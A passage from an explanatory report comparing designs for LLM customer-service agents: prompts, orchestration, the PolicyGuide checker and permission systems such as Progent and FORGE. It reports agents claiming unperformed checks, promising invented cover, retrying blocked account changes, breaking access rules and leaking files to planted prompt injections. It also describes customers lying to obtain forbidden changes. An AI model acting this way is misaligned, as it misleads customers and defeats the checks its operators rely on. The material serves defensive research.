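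*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same team, casts doubt on whether orchestration itself causes so many failures. The team also ran the travel procedure with an orchestrated version of Qwen 2.5 3B, which they estimate to be about one-seventieth the size of Claude. It failed in only 4.5% of conversations, against 24% for Claude with LangGraph and 11.5% for Claude with the full prompt. The small model wrote less natural replies and coped worse with changes. Its average score for task success was also lower than Claude's under either design, because it mostly scored a 4 where Claude often scored a 5. But it usually reached the end, so some of the 24% probably reflects how this particular LangGraph agent was built or how it interacted with Claude.

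### Calls, tokens and price

The full prompt needs fewer model calls but more tokens. Each cell gives the average per conversation for the full prompt, then for LangGraph.

| | Travel | Zoom | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 8.7 / 10.8 | 6.9 / 9.4 | 10.0 / 17.3 |
| Tokens | 27,687 / 17,645 | 21,429 / 12,517 | 68,132 / 42,876 |
| Price | $0.103 / $0.077 | $0.076 / $0.054 | $0.223 / $0.174 |

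Only about half of LangGraph's additional calls in insurance were for routing. The rest came from longer conversations, which averaged 26.4 turns instead of 19.0. The additional calls also increase waiting time. Dennis, Patil and colleagues report that an insurance conversation took 120.8 seconds of processing with LangGraph and 52.8 seconds with the full prompt, a difference that people on the phone would notice.

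The full prompt uses more tokens than LangGraph because every call repeats the whole procedure. It costs 1.3 to 1.4 times as much. The difference in cost is smaller than the difference in tokens because the extra tokens are all input, which costs $3 per million tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $15 for output.

Those costs are calculated at the full rate for every token. Model companies offer prompt caching, which stores the processed beginning of a prompt so that later calls can reuse it at a discount. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, rereading stored text with Sonnet 4.5 costs $0.30 per million tokens, a tenth of the usual price. Sending the 4,000-token insurance procedure ten times accounts for about $0.12 of the conversation's $0.223 cost. With caching, this would fall below $0.03, and the whole conversation would cost about $0.13, less than the $0.174 for LangGraph.

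LangGraph's agent would benefit less, because it puts each node's text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. Changing that text invalidates the stored copy of everything after it. A developer could avoid this by placing the node's text after the conversation. The savings also depend on how quickly the customer replies, because the stored copy expires after five minutes without use unless the company pays for a longer period. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% across three model providers in long agent tasks. The higher price of the full prompt is therefore a weak argument for orchestration.

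For companies with very many conversations, Dennis, Patil and colleagues propose training a small model on thousands of example conversations until it follows the procedure without a flowchart or an orchestrator. They estimate that this costs 128 to 462 times less per conversation than the full prompt. Their 8-billion-parameter model failed in 9% of insurance conversations, compared with 5% for the full prompt and 17% for LangGraph. But GPT-4.1 rated its task success at 4.16, below the 4.64 it gave Claude with LangGraph. Every change to the procedure also requires retraining, which takes 30 to 50 minutes on a server with eight fast processors or three to four hours on a single one. The running system would also contain no written procedure for an auditor to inspect.

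### Conversations without consequences

None of the agents had any tools, so they could not look up a policy, book a flight or pay a claim. There were no permissions to enforce and no transactions to get wrong. In the deer case, the full-prompt agent told the customer, "I've confirmed your information", although it had no policy database. The conversation scored 5 for task success. In a working claims department, the same sentence could mean that the agent had skipped the identity check.

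The scoring can even reward a false promise. In an example from Dennis, Patil and colleagues, a customer's car has been stolen. The specially trained small model promises a rental car at up to $40 a day, says it can authorise one immediately, and scores 5 for task success. Claude with LangGraph also invents some rental cover, but when the customer asks about gap insurance (which pays off the rest of a car loan), it says it can't see any on the policy and offers to have someone check. When the customer insists on an answer, it transfers the call. That conversation scored 3 and so counts as a failure, though an insurer might well prefer how Claude handled the call.

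The published judge prompt also contains no flowchart, so the judge can assess whether a conversation seemed to reach its end but can't check each required step against the procedure. Task success, described as following the procedure to a terminal state, is therefore a weaker measure of process validity than that description suggests.

Rare, serious errors also barely change an average score. If 199 conversations scored 5 and one disastrous conversation scored 1, the average would still be 4.98. Even an agent that made no wrongful payments in 200 conversations could have a true error rate as high as 1.5%, since an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making none (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an insurer with 100,000 claims a year would make 1,500 wrongful payments. Each design also handled each scenario only once, so the results don't show whether an agent would treat the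 same customer the same way twice.

The experiment's scripts varied how vague or sceptical customers were, but gave none of them a reason to cheat by impersonating somebody or talking the agent out of a check. Simulated customers also tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same τ-bench tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Dennis and colleagues used the same simulated customer for both designs, so the choice of customer doesn't explain why the full prompt did better, but the difference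 between the designs could be larger or smaller with real people.

### Routing by model or by code

LangChain's documentation describes the arrows in a LangGraph graph as ordinary functions, which can call a model or run plain code. Dennis and colleagues had a model choose the next step at every hub. They expect similar failures in any system that gives instructions node by node and routes with extra model calls. That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't cover orchestrators that route in code.

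Code could have handled part of the travel procedure. An orchestrator could store the destination, dates, number of travellers and budget in four fields and move on only when all four were full. A model would still have to fill in the fields from what the customer said and could make mistakes, but the procedure could not continue with the budget field empty.

Companies can have reasons to use LangGraph besides better conversation. In *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph*, a guide for developers, Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) recommend it for work that has to pause, recover from failures or leave a record of which branch ran and why. In one example, the software drafts an answer to the question of whether a company can dismiss an employee immediately for expense fraud. It rates the risk as high, saves its state and waits for a person to approve the draft. After approval, it resumes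 from the saved state and writes a record of the decision. They advise against using a graph when the task has no branches, pauses or audit requirement. Dennis and colleagues didn't test these features, and the guide contains no measurements to show that companies benefit from them.

Dennis and colleagues themselves name four cases in which orchestration may still help:

- systems that use different models for different steps, such as one that reads documents and another that writes code
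- agents that use tools and have to keep track of outside databases or files
- open-ended tasks without a procedure, such as research
- smaller models that follow instructions less reliably

Tool use is the most important of these for a bank or a hospital. The researchers also note that the procedure has to fit in the prompt, which was easy here because even the insurance procedure took up only 2% of the text Claude can read at once.

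Nobody appears to have published a replication. In *Loop, graph or prompt*, the software company noze points out that a model did the judging and that the test used a procedure defined in advance, the condition most favourable to the full prompt. noze still recommends starting with the procedure in the prompt and adding structure only when a task requires it. That advice fits conversations like the ones in this test, but the test provides no evidence about agents with tools. For a customer-service agent with tools, *PolicyGuide* (2026) instead gives the whole graph to a second model, which gives the agent its next step.

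## PolicyGuide, an outside checker that tracks the procedure

JourneyBench and the LangGraph test both compared a full prompt with step-by-step instructions for the same model. *PolicyGuide*, an August 2026 paper by Seongjae Kang, Taehyung Yu and Sung Ju Hwang of the South Korean university KAIST, instead tests adding a second model. This model tracks the procedure and gives the agent its next step, while the agent keeps the full policy and all its tools. With this checker, GPT-5.4 completed 61% of telecom support tasks in all four attempts, compared with 19% without it. In retail, the checker made almost no difference.

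Among the four designs in the refund example, PolicyGuide is an outside checker, but it works mostly through advice.

### The τ²-bench tasks

Kang and colleagues used τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark with the $54.04 water bottle. Its 50 airline and 114 retail tasks work as before, with real tool calls on simulated accounts. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer has to do part of the work. The agent has 13 tools for customer accounts, such as one for sending a payment request. The simulated customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone, such as reading its status bar or switching off airplane mode. To fix the phone, the agent has to tell the customer what to do and wait for the result.

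Guiding a customer was harder than doing the work directly. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher when it controlled the phone itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Some of the simulated customers are difficult by design, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and interrupts with anxious questions.

For the telecom tasks, software checks only the final state, for instance whether the phone has service again, so skipping steps doesn't lower the agent's score. The simulated customers also make mistakes. Reviewers who read a sample of conversations for Barres and colleagues found that these mistakes made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the retail ones and 6% of the telecom ones.

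### How the checker finds the next step

GPT-5.4 turns each company's policy into a graph before any conversation starts. A node can be a question for the customer, a lookup, a decision, or permission to use a tool that changes an account. The telecom graph has 127 nodes, the retail graph 104 and the airline graph 158. Each node has a condition that must hold before the conversation can move past it.

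A condition such as "Has the agent checked the order's status?" is met as soon as the agent looks, even if the order is ineligible. The instructions for building the graph therefore require conditions about the result, such as "the order's status is pending". Software then tests whether every node is reachable and whether the account-changing tools have permission nodes. Kang and colleagues compared the finished graphs with the policies but did not edit the graphs.

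During a conversation, the checker runs each time the customer sends a message, before the agent replies. It receives the policy, the graph, the conversation, the tool results and the stored position of every open request. In one call, it does the following:

1. It matches the customer's messages to the open requests. A new request starts at the graph's entry, a continuing one resumes at its stored position, and an abandoned one is dropped from the record.
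2. For each request, it compares the current node's condition with the evidence. If the condition holds, it moves to the next node and repeats the comparison.
3. At the first unmet condition it stops and writes an instruction that names the missing step and how to complete it.

Ordinary code then saves the new positions and the list of permitted tools, and adds the instruction to the agent's input. If the agent calls an account-changing tool that isn't on the list, the code removes the call and runs the checker again.

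The customer's messages count as evidence of the customer's own choices and consent. Every other fact has to come from a tool result. Code stores the position in the procedure, but a language model decides whether each condition holds, so although the code can reject a node that doesn't exist, it can't detect that the model has moved past a real node too early.

### A suspended phone line, step by step

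Suppose a customer writes that her phone has no service. She says she has paid every bill and asks the agent to just switch her line back on, but the company has suspended it because of an unpaid bill. A simplified conversation, based on the steps in the telecom policy, could go as follows.

| Evidence after the customer's message | First unmet step | Instruction to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| She reports no service and says all bills are paid | Identify the customer | Ask for a phone number, a customer ID, or a name and date of birth |
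| She gives her phone number | Diagnose the fault | Find the account, then ask what the phone's status bar shows |
| The status bar shows no service, and the phone's settings and SIM card are in order | Check the line | Look up the line and its bills, then offer to take payment for any overdue bill |
| The line is suspended, one bill is overdue, and she agrees to pay | Request payment | Send a payment request and tell her where to find it |
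| She accepts the request | Take the payment | Make the payment, then verify that the bill's status is "Paid" |
| The bill is paid and her contract is still running | Restore the line | Lift the suspension, then ask her to restart the phone |
| She has restarted the phone | Verify the repair | Ask her to read the status bar again |

The user's claim that she has paid every bill does not advance the request, because a bill's status has to come from a lookup. She also never asked to pay a bill. The checker is instructed to open the payment as a second request and to close the first only after the repair is complete. The system can do this because it stores a separate position for each request. An orchestrator that stores only one stage would need a planned route from troubleshooting to billing and back.

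### Results in the three domains

Two months before PolicyGuide, *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a simpler checker that acts only when the agent tries to change an account. The results below are pass^4 scores with GPT-5.4 as both the agent and the checker.

| Domain | Agent alone | With PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuide | PolicyGuide's gain over agent alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
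| Airline | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 | 0.160 (0.020 to 0.300) |
| Retail | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 | 0.018 (−0.070 to 0.105) |
| Telecom | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 | 0.421 (0.316 to 0.526) |

The retail gain is two tasks out of 114, which is not statistically significant, while the telecom gain is 48 tasks. In the airline domain, PolicyGuide clearly beat the agent alone, but it led PolicyGuard by only two tasks, well within chance. Only the telecom results therefore show a clear advantage from tracking the whole procedure rather than just checking account changes.

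The policies may explain this. Kang and colleagues listed every requirement in each policy and marked those that fix the sequence of steps, such as lifting a suspension only after the customer has paid. They marked 27 of 50 requirements in telecom, but only 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 in retail. A retail agent mostly has to establish several facts before it changes a customer's order, and it can do so in any sequence.

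The other models were tested only on airline tasks, so the large telecom gain comes from a single model. With PolicyGuide, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0.48 to 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.72 to 0.78, a difference of three tasks for Claude. Claude also reached 0.78 with PolicyGuard.

Both papers also score tasks that call for a refusal separately from tasks that call for an action. These separate scores are hard to interpret for telecom because one paper counts 88 refusal tasks and the other 43, even though the two papers' overall scores are identical, both for the agent alone and for PolicyGuard.

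### Newer and better-configured models without a checker

GPT-5.4 can do much better on the telecom tasks without a checker than it did in Kang and colleagues' test, where it succeeded in 38.4% of attempts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that it completed 98.9% of the tasks at its highest reasoning effort and 64.3% with no reasoning effort. Kang and colleagues don't state a reasoning setting, but their figure is much closer to OpenAI's result without reasoning. It is still 26 points lower, so the two tests probably also differed in their prompts or simulated customers.

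OpenAI's 98.9% is for single attempts, but it also implies a minimum for pass^4. If 1.1% of attempts fail, on average at most 4 × 1.1% = 4.4% of groups of four attempts contain a failure, so pass^4 is at least 0.956. That is far above the 0.614 that GPT-5.4 reached with PolicyGuide. A company that only cares about the final state might therefore gain more by letting the agent reason than by adding a checker. But the telecom score doesn't measure the steps in between, so it is not evidence that the model followed the procedure.

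The successor benchmark leaves more room for improvement. Sierra, which develops the τ-bench series, released τ³-bench in March 2026. In its banking tasks, described by Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. According to Sierra's announcement, the best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. The success rate rose to only 40% when the researchers supplied the right documents, so finding the rules was not the only difficulty. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* leaderboard, the best models have since reached 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) and 50.7% (Grok 4.6). The company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the banking and telecom tasks as legacy evaluations, so the leaderboard may not include the latest models.

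Some failures on the older tasks also come from errors in the benchmark. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard reports grading or wording problems in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. On the other 26, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of attempts without a checker, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Barres and colleagues corrected some of the tasks for τ²-bench, and Sierra made further corrections for τ³-bench. Wrong answer keys affect agents both with and without a checker, but they make the absolute scores less meaningful.

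### Testing the graph and the checker separately

PolicyGuide adds both a graph and a second model, the checker. To find out which matters, Kang and colleagues tested one version with the graph in the agent's own prompt and no checker, and another with a checker that had only the policy text. The scores are again pass^4, covering all 50 airline tasks but only 40 each for retail and telecom.

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
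|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.460 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
| Checker without the graph | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
| Checker with the graph | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

In telecom, the graph alone added 3 tasks out of 40 and the checker alone added 4, but together they added 17. The checker without the graph could write out as much reasoning before each reply, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. It also kept notes on each request from turn to turn, but it had no graph nodes for recording a position.

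Putting the graph in the prompt made the retail agent much worse, whereas the full prompt had done better in Dennis and colleagues' test. But their prompt used plain numbered steps, and their agent had no tools. The retail graph has 104 nodes in a format meant for a checker, and the agent had to follow it while also talking to the customer and choosing tools. Barres and colleagues had earlier rewritten the telecom manual as a more explicit workflow, which slightly improved the results of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. A more readable graph might therefore have done less harm, or even helped.

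The retail column also makes the full system look better than it is. On these 40 tasks, PolicyGuide completed 29 and the agent alone 23, but on all 114 tasks they completed 70 and 68. If the 114-task totals include the results from these 40, PolicyGuide completed 41 of the other 74 tasks and the agent alone 45.

Kang and colleagues also compared PolicyGuide with FlowAgent, a 2025 system by Shi and colleagues that also controls an agent with a written workflow. FlowAgent keeps the procedure in the agent's prompt, and its software checks that tool calls come in a permitted order and don't repeat. Kang and colleagues automatically converted their telecom graph into FlowAgent's format. On the 40 telecom tasks, FlowAgent scored 0.350, PolicyGuide 0.675 and PolicyGuard 0.325. The test was hard for FlowAgent because many telecom steps are instructions to the customer rather than tool calls, and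 because FlowAgent's developers did not prepare the workflow.

Having a separate model do the checking also seems to help. In the PolicyGuard experiments, GPT-5.4 reviewed its own account changes with the same policy and checklist that the outside checker used. This self-review raised its airline score from 0.46 to 0.50, while the outside checker raised it to 0.58. The gap between the two methods is only four tasks, and only GPT-5.4 was tested this way.

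### Why checking only account changes is too late

When the agent tries to change an account, PolicyGuard's second model checks the conversation against a checklist for that tool. It then allows the call or blocks it with an explanation of what is missing. It needs the conversation because a booking call looks the same whether or not the customer has agreed to it. When Kang and colleagues ran one version of PolicyGuard without the dialogue, the agent failed in all 104 runs that required an account change. ToolGuard, an older system, uses coded checks that use only the details of the call. It blocked so many legitimate changes that Claude Sonnet 4.6's airline score fell from 0.72 to 0.58.

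But even a perfect check at this point would miss errors that the agent had already made. *PolicyGuide* includes a theorem about this. Let *P* be the set of valid histories, the partial conversations that the agent could still complete in accordance with the procedure. A first deviation is a pair (*h*, *e*), where *h* is a valid history that can actually occur and *e* is an agent action that would make *h* invalid. Let *D* be the set of all first deviations, and let *C* be the subset of *D* for which the checker acts after *h* and before *e* takes effect.

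The theorem assumes an ideal, binding checker. Such a checker permits an action exactly when the resulting history is valid, and the agent cannot override its refusals. Then

every conversation stays valid ⇔ *C* = *D*.

The checker has to act before every possible first deviation from the procedure. Every conversation starts out valid, and it stays valid if the checker stops any action that would make it invalid. If the checker misses even one first deviation, the agent can take that invalid action in some conversation, and nothing later can make the history valid again, because no compliant conversation begins that way.

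A checker that acts only on account changes covers a first deviation only if *e* is an account change. With the suspended line, the agent could tell the customer to reset her network settings before asking what the status bar shows, or say, without checking, that the bill is paid. Both actions break the procedure, but neither changes an account. Some telecom faults need only repairs on the customer's phone, so PolicyGuard might never act in those conversations. This fits its telecom result of 23 completed tasks, one more than the agent alone.

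The theorem follows quite directly from its definitions and gives no guarantee for PolicyGuide as tested. The checker is a language model and can misjudge a condition. It also runs mainly when the customer sends a message, so the agent may take several actions before the next check. Most importantly, its instructions are advisory. After removing one unauthorised account change, the software lets further ones through until the customer's next message. When Kang and colleagues forced retries at 13 saved points in earlier conversations, the software stopped every first attempt but let all 182 retries through. If an error prevents the checker from running, the conversation continues without it.

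A company could instead block an account-changing tool until the checker authorises its use. Kang and colleagues suggest this for stricter settings but did not test it. It would prevent the retries, but each mistaken refusal would also block a legitimate request.

### Successful runs that skipped steps

Because the telecom score does not measure the order of steps, Kang and colleagues audited the conversations separately, as reviewers do with clinical calls. Two of the researchers independently wrote rules from the telecom policy and support manual, then compared and combined their drafts. The rules cover identification, diagnosis before repair, the customer's consent, the order of repairs and a final check that the repair worked. The audit covered four attempts at each of the 40 tasks, or 160 runs per version.

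| Version | Correct outcome | Correct outcome with every required step | Share of successful runs with every step | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 79 | 28 | 35.4% | 17.5% |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 | 23.9% | 13.1% |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 78 | 63 | 80.8% | 39.4% |
| Checker without the graph | 104 | 68 | 65.4% | 42.5% |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 | 63.4% | 56.2% |

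In its successful runs, the unaided agent met 86.4% of the procedure's requirements, but nearly two-thirds of those runs broke at least one. Errors accumulate here too. If each run had seven independent requirements, only about 36% of runs would meet all of them (0.864⁷ ≈ 0.36).

The graph in the agent's prompt looks much better in this audit than in the pass^4 table. It barely changed the number of correct outcomes but more than doubled the number of runs that also followed every step, from 28 to 63. A bank that has to prove it followed its procedure might value that improvement, which the ordinary benchmark score does not show. PolicyGuide still produced the most runs that got both the outcome and the procedure right, because it completed so many more tasks, but 52 of its 142 successful runs missed or misplaced a step.

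The checker itself sometimes caused failures. Of PolicyGuide's 18 failed runs, 10 ended after the checker told the agent to transfer the customer to a person, although the policy offered another repair. In the other 8, the agent said a transfer was necessary but never made it.

The auditors worked separately at first, but both co-wrote the paper and developed PolicyGuide. Their rules also come from the same documents as the graph. An outside team might interpret ambiguous instructions differently, but it would have to judge a great many runs differently to close the gap between 17.5% and 56.2%.

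### Customers who try to manipulate the agent

Kang and colleagues also used 20 airline tasks from CRAFT, a test by Nakash and colleagues (2025) in which simulated customers lie about their eligibility to get forbidden changes. The attacks succeeded in 20.0% of attempts against the agent alone, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. With four attempts per task, these rates equal 16, 10 and 7 successful attacks out of 80.

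The checker reduced the number of successful attacks by a little over half. The paper describes this as preventing 91.3% of the attacks, but the agent alone already resisted 80%. The sample is too small to estimate the reduction precisely. A reduction makes sense, because a customer who falsely claims to be a Gold member can't satisfy a condition that requires a membership record.

The same rule makes the checker depend on accurate tool results. Kang and colleagues didn't test PolicyGuide with false results, but they did test PolicyGuard, by inserting a false note of prior approval into lookup results. The agent still refused correctly in all four attempts on 67% of the tasks without PolicyGuard and on 92% with it.

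### Cost and delay

The checker adds about $0.40 per conversation to the cost of running the agent, from $0.34 in retail to $0.56 in telecom. It runs 7 to 11 times per conversation and writes more than 2,000 tokens each time, mostly to record its reasoning about each node. This output accounts for about 70% of the cost, so caching the policy and graph saves less than it would for an agent with a long prompt and short replies.

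The delay may be a bigger problem than the price. An average telecom test took 45.5 seconds with the agent alone and about 250 seconds with PolicyGuide, and the slowdown was similar in the other domains. Each run of the checker adds roughly 20 seconds. A customer might accept this in a text chat, but probably not on the phone.

A smaller checker would be cheaper, though probably less accurate. When Kang and colleagues replaced PolicyGuard's GPT-5.4 checker with GPT-5.4-mini, the total cost per airline conversation fell by about 13%, but the gain in pass^4 shrank from 12 points to 6.

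## Limiting which tools the model can use at each stage

PolicyGuide's software removed an unauthorised account change only on the first attempt, then let repeated attempts through until the customer's next message. Stage-specific permissions are stricter because code outside the model checks the current stage before every tool call and runs the call only if that stage allows it, however often the model tries.

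### Telling, hiding and rejecting

A prompt that forbids a tool works only if the model obeys it, as in the refund example. A developer can instead hide the tool by leaving it out of the list that the model receives, as JourneyBench's orchestrator did at each node. But hiding works only on whole tools, so a model that needs to order one medicine must receive the same ordering tool as a model that may order anything.

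Rejecting calls in code can be more precise than hiding tools. The model still sees the tool, but the software checks the stage, the tool and the inputs against a table of permissions before running each call. If it refuses a call, it can return the reason so the model can take the missing step. Many systems could sensibly do both, hiding tools to keep the model's choices simple and checking calls in code so that safety doesn't depend on the hiding.

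### A permission table for a pharmacy

Suppose a pharmacy uses a model to handle requests for repeat medicines in four stages. The conversation leaves the Identify stage when a lookup finds the patient. It leaves Check when the lookup of her prescription shows a repeat left, and it leaves Approve when a pharmacist's approval appears in the database.

| Tool | Identify | Check | Approve | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
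| Find patient | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read prescriptions | No | This patient's only | This patient's only | This patient's only |
| Ask the pharmacist | No | No | Yes | No |
| Order medicine | No | No | No | Approved medicine and quantity only |
| Change prescription | No | No | No | No |

A patient gives her name and date of birth, the lookup finds her record, and she asks for 28 blood-pressure tablets. Her prescription has a repeat left, and the pharmacist approves the request. The model then calls the ordering tool with her record number, the medicine and a quantity of 28. The code checks that the stage is Order and that all three inputs match what the pharmacist approved, then places the order.

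Suppose instead that she writes during Check that she has run out and can't wait for a pharmacist. The model responds by requesting the same order. Because the stage is Check, the code refuses the call and returns a message that a pharmacist has to approve the order first. The model can then explain this to her and look up her prescription, as Check requires.

A fixed allow-list, one list of permitted tools for the whole conversation, treats these two cases the same. The pharmacy needs the ordering tool for this task, so the tool would have to be on the list from the first message. *MasDrift* (2026), which deals with teams of agents, therefore gives every tool a rule with a scope and a stage. The stage can be "current request", "after approval" or "never". If a rule is missing or malformed, the software asks the user to confirm the call instead of allowing it.

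### How Progent writes and enforces a policy

The best-known system of this kind is Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to defend against indirect prompt injection. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Progent applies the principle of least privilege by giving an agent only the permissions its task requires.

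A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its inputs. For the pharmacy, a rule could allow the ordering tool when the patient is number 4471, the medicine is the approved one and the quantity is at most 28. The software lets a call through if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. It blocks all other calls, including those that no rule matches. By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task. A developer can choose to stop the agent or ask the user instead.

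In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in a colleague's email. At first, the policy only allows the agent to search for that email. The colleague wants a summary of recent emails posted on the chat service Slack, so the policy expands to cover reading mail and posting on Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to posts addressed to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the code blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

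A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This creates a risk, because the text that prompts a change may come from an attacker. Progent therefore compares the policies with a solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the software applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

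*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

that is, when the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval from a person or from a setting that the developer chose in advance. In one benchmark, only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

Passing a gate in the pharmacy is also an expansion, since the ordering tool becomes available. The pharmacist's decision serves as the approval.

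A pharmacy or bank would have to use Progent differently from the email example. Progent assumes that the user is honest and derives the first permissions from the user's request. A bank can't do this with a caller who may be lying about her identity. It would have to put its own procedure into fixed rules written by people, which Shi and colleagues call generic policies. The software checks these rules first, and a policy written by a model can't override their prohibitions.

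### Progent's effect on attacks and tasks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with attacks planted in the tool results. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

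In these tests the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee against unapproved expansion contributed nothing to the results. The first policy, which the model wrote before the agent had read any outside text, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5% by itself. Most of the protection came from a narrow initial list and blocking everything else. No attacks succeeded when a human reviewed the policies, but this is a best case that assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness.

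The remaining failures on ASB mostly involved attack tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules prevented all of these failures. Progent makes less difference with newer models. AgentDojo attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent, and 0.5% with it.

Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks in which planted text steers the agent towards a different, equally legitimate hotel. An agent with permission to book hotels can make that booking without breaking any rule, so permissions cannot prevent these attacks.

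### Rules that depend on earlier events

A stage summarises what has happened so far in a single value. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keep the full history instead. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*.) Their system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with arrows from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action takes effect, the software checks it against rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. One such rule reads

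Deny(*a*) :- ProtectedAPICall(*a*), not HasApproval(*a*).

It blocks action *a* if *a* is a protected call and its history contains no approval.

The history matters when earlier work goes out of date. In one of the paper's case studies, a coding agent may publish its changes only after security scans have covered every recent edit. If the agent edits a file after the scan, it has to scan again. A system that stored only the stage "scanned" would let the new edit through, unless a developer had added a transition back to the scanning stage. The pharmacy has the same problem if the patient asks for a different quantity after the approval, so its table requires the order to match the approved quantity.

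Palumbo and colleagues also tested a group of GPT-4.1 agents that look for links between medicines and health problems in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drug labels. Before requesting a label, each agent must register and receive approval for its current session. When only instructions enforced this rule, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs and broke the rule in every run. FORGE blocked 40 requests, after which the agents obtained the approvals and tried again, and they followed the rule in all 15 runs. The answers were correct in every run under both designs. The average run took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 seconds without it.

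For customer service, the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench were translated into Datalog. All the agents kept the written policy in their prompts, so the comparison isolates the effect of enforcement. The scores are pass^4, in percent.

| Model | Airline, prompt only | Airline, enforced | Retail, prompt only | Retail, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
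| GPT-5.2 | 34.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76.0 | 68.0 | 74.6 | 77.2 |

With enforcement, GPT-5.2 completed 14 more of the 50 airline tasks. Gemini completed four fewer, which could be chance. The cases with refused calls are stronger evidence for enforcement. The software refused at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of model and airline task. Enforcement added 15 successes in those 33, slightly more than the net gain of 14 across all 150. Refusing a call and giving the reason evidently helped the agents finish correctly.

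The check itself typically took less than a millisecond, compared with about 20 seconds for each run of PolicyGuide's checker. It is this fast only when code can evaluate the rules. Some of the airline rules refer to what the customer said, such as her reason for cancelling, and the software still has to interpret her words correctly to apply them.

### The price of stricter rules

Enforcement doesn't always raise task completion. Palumbo and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo in five rounds, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. Every defence in the table also reminds the model of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

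| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Irrelevant tools hidden | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Calls rejected by source of request and inputs | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| Calls rejected after any untrusted text | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The last defence blocks any consequential action once the agent has read text from an untrusted source. This fits poorly with office work, where many tasks begin with an email. The defence in the row above instead checks whether the user requested the action and whether the action's target comes from an acceptable source.

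Whether the additional safety justifies leaving more tasks unfinished depends on how common attacks are. If 10 of 1,000 tasks contain an attack, the rules on source and inputs would prevent about 1.3 more successful attacks than the reminder alone, but leave about 211 more tasks unfinished. The rules are therefore justified only if a successful attack does at least 160 times as much damage as an unfinished task. For hiding tools, the ratio is about 93. A wrongful bank transfer may easily do that much damage, but a misdirected chat message probably won't.

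Shi and colleagues report no comparable loss for Progent on the same benchmark. In their test, Progent allowed fewer successful attacks than hiding tools did, and the agent completed more tasks. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the undefended agent fell for 39.9% of attacks in one test and 25.2% in the other. The results differ possibly because Progent writes a new policy for each request, whereas FORGE needs rules set in advance that fit every request. FORGE's fixed rules may have helped in customer service because a customer-service procedure is much narrower than general office work.

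### Why instructions are weak evidence of safety

An agent may follow its instructions in every test and still break them later. In one test of enforcement, Palumbo and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini not to leak confidential data, then gave it a document with planted instructions. It sent top-secret files to the attacker in all five trials. All three versions with enforcement completed the legitimate task without leaking anything. Five trials with a small, older model are little evidence about current models, but newer models also break explicit rules.

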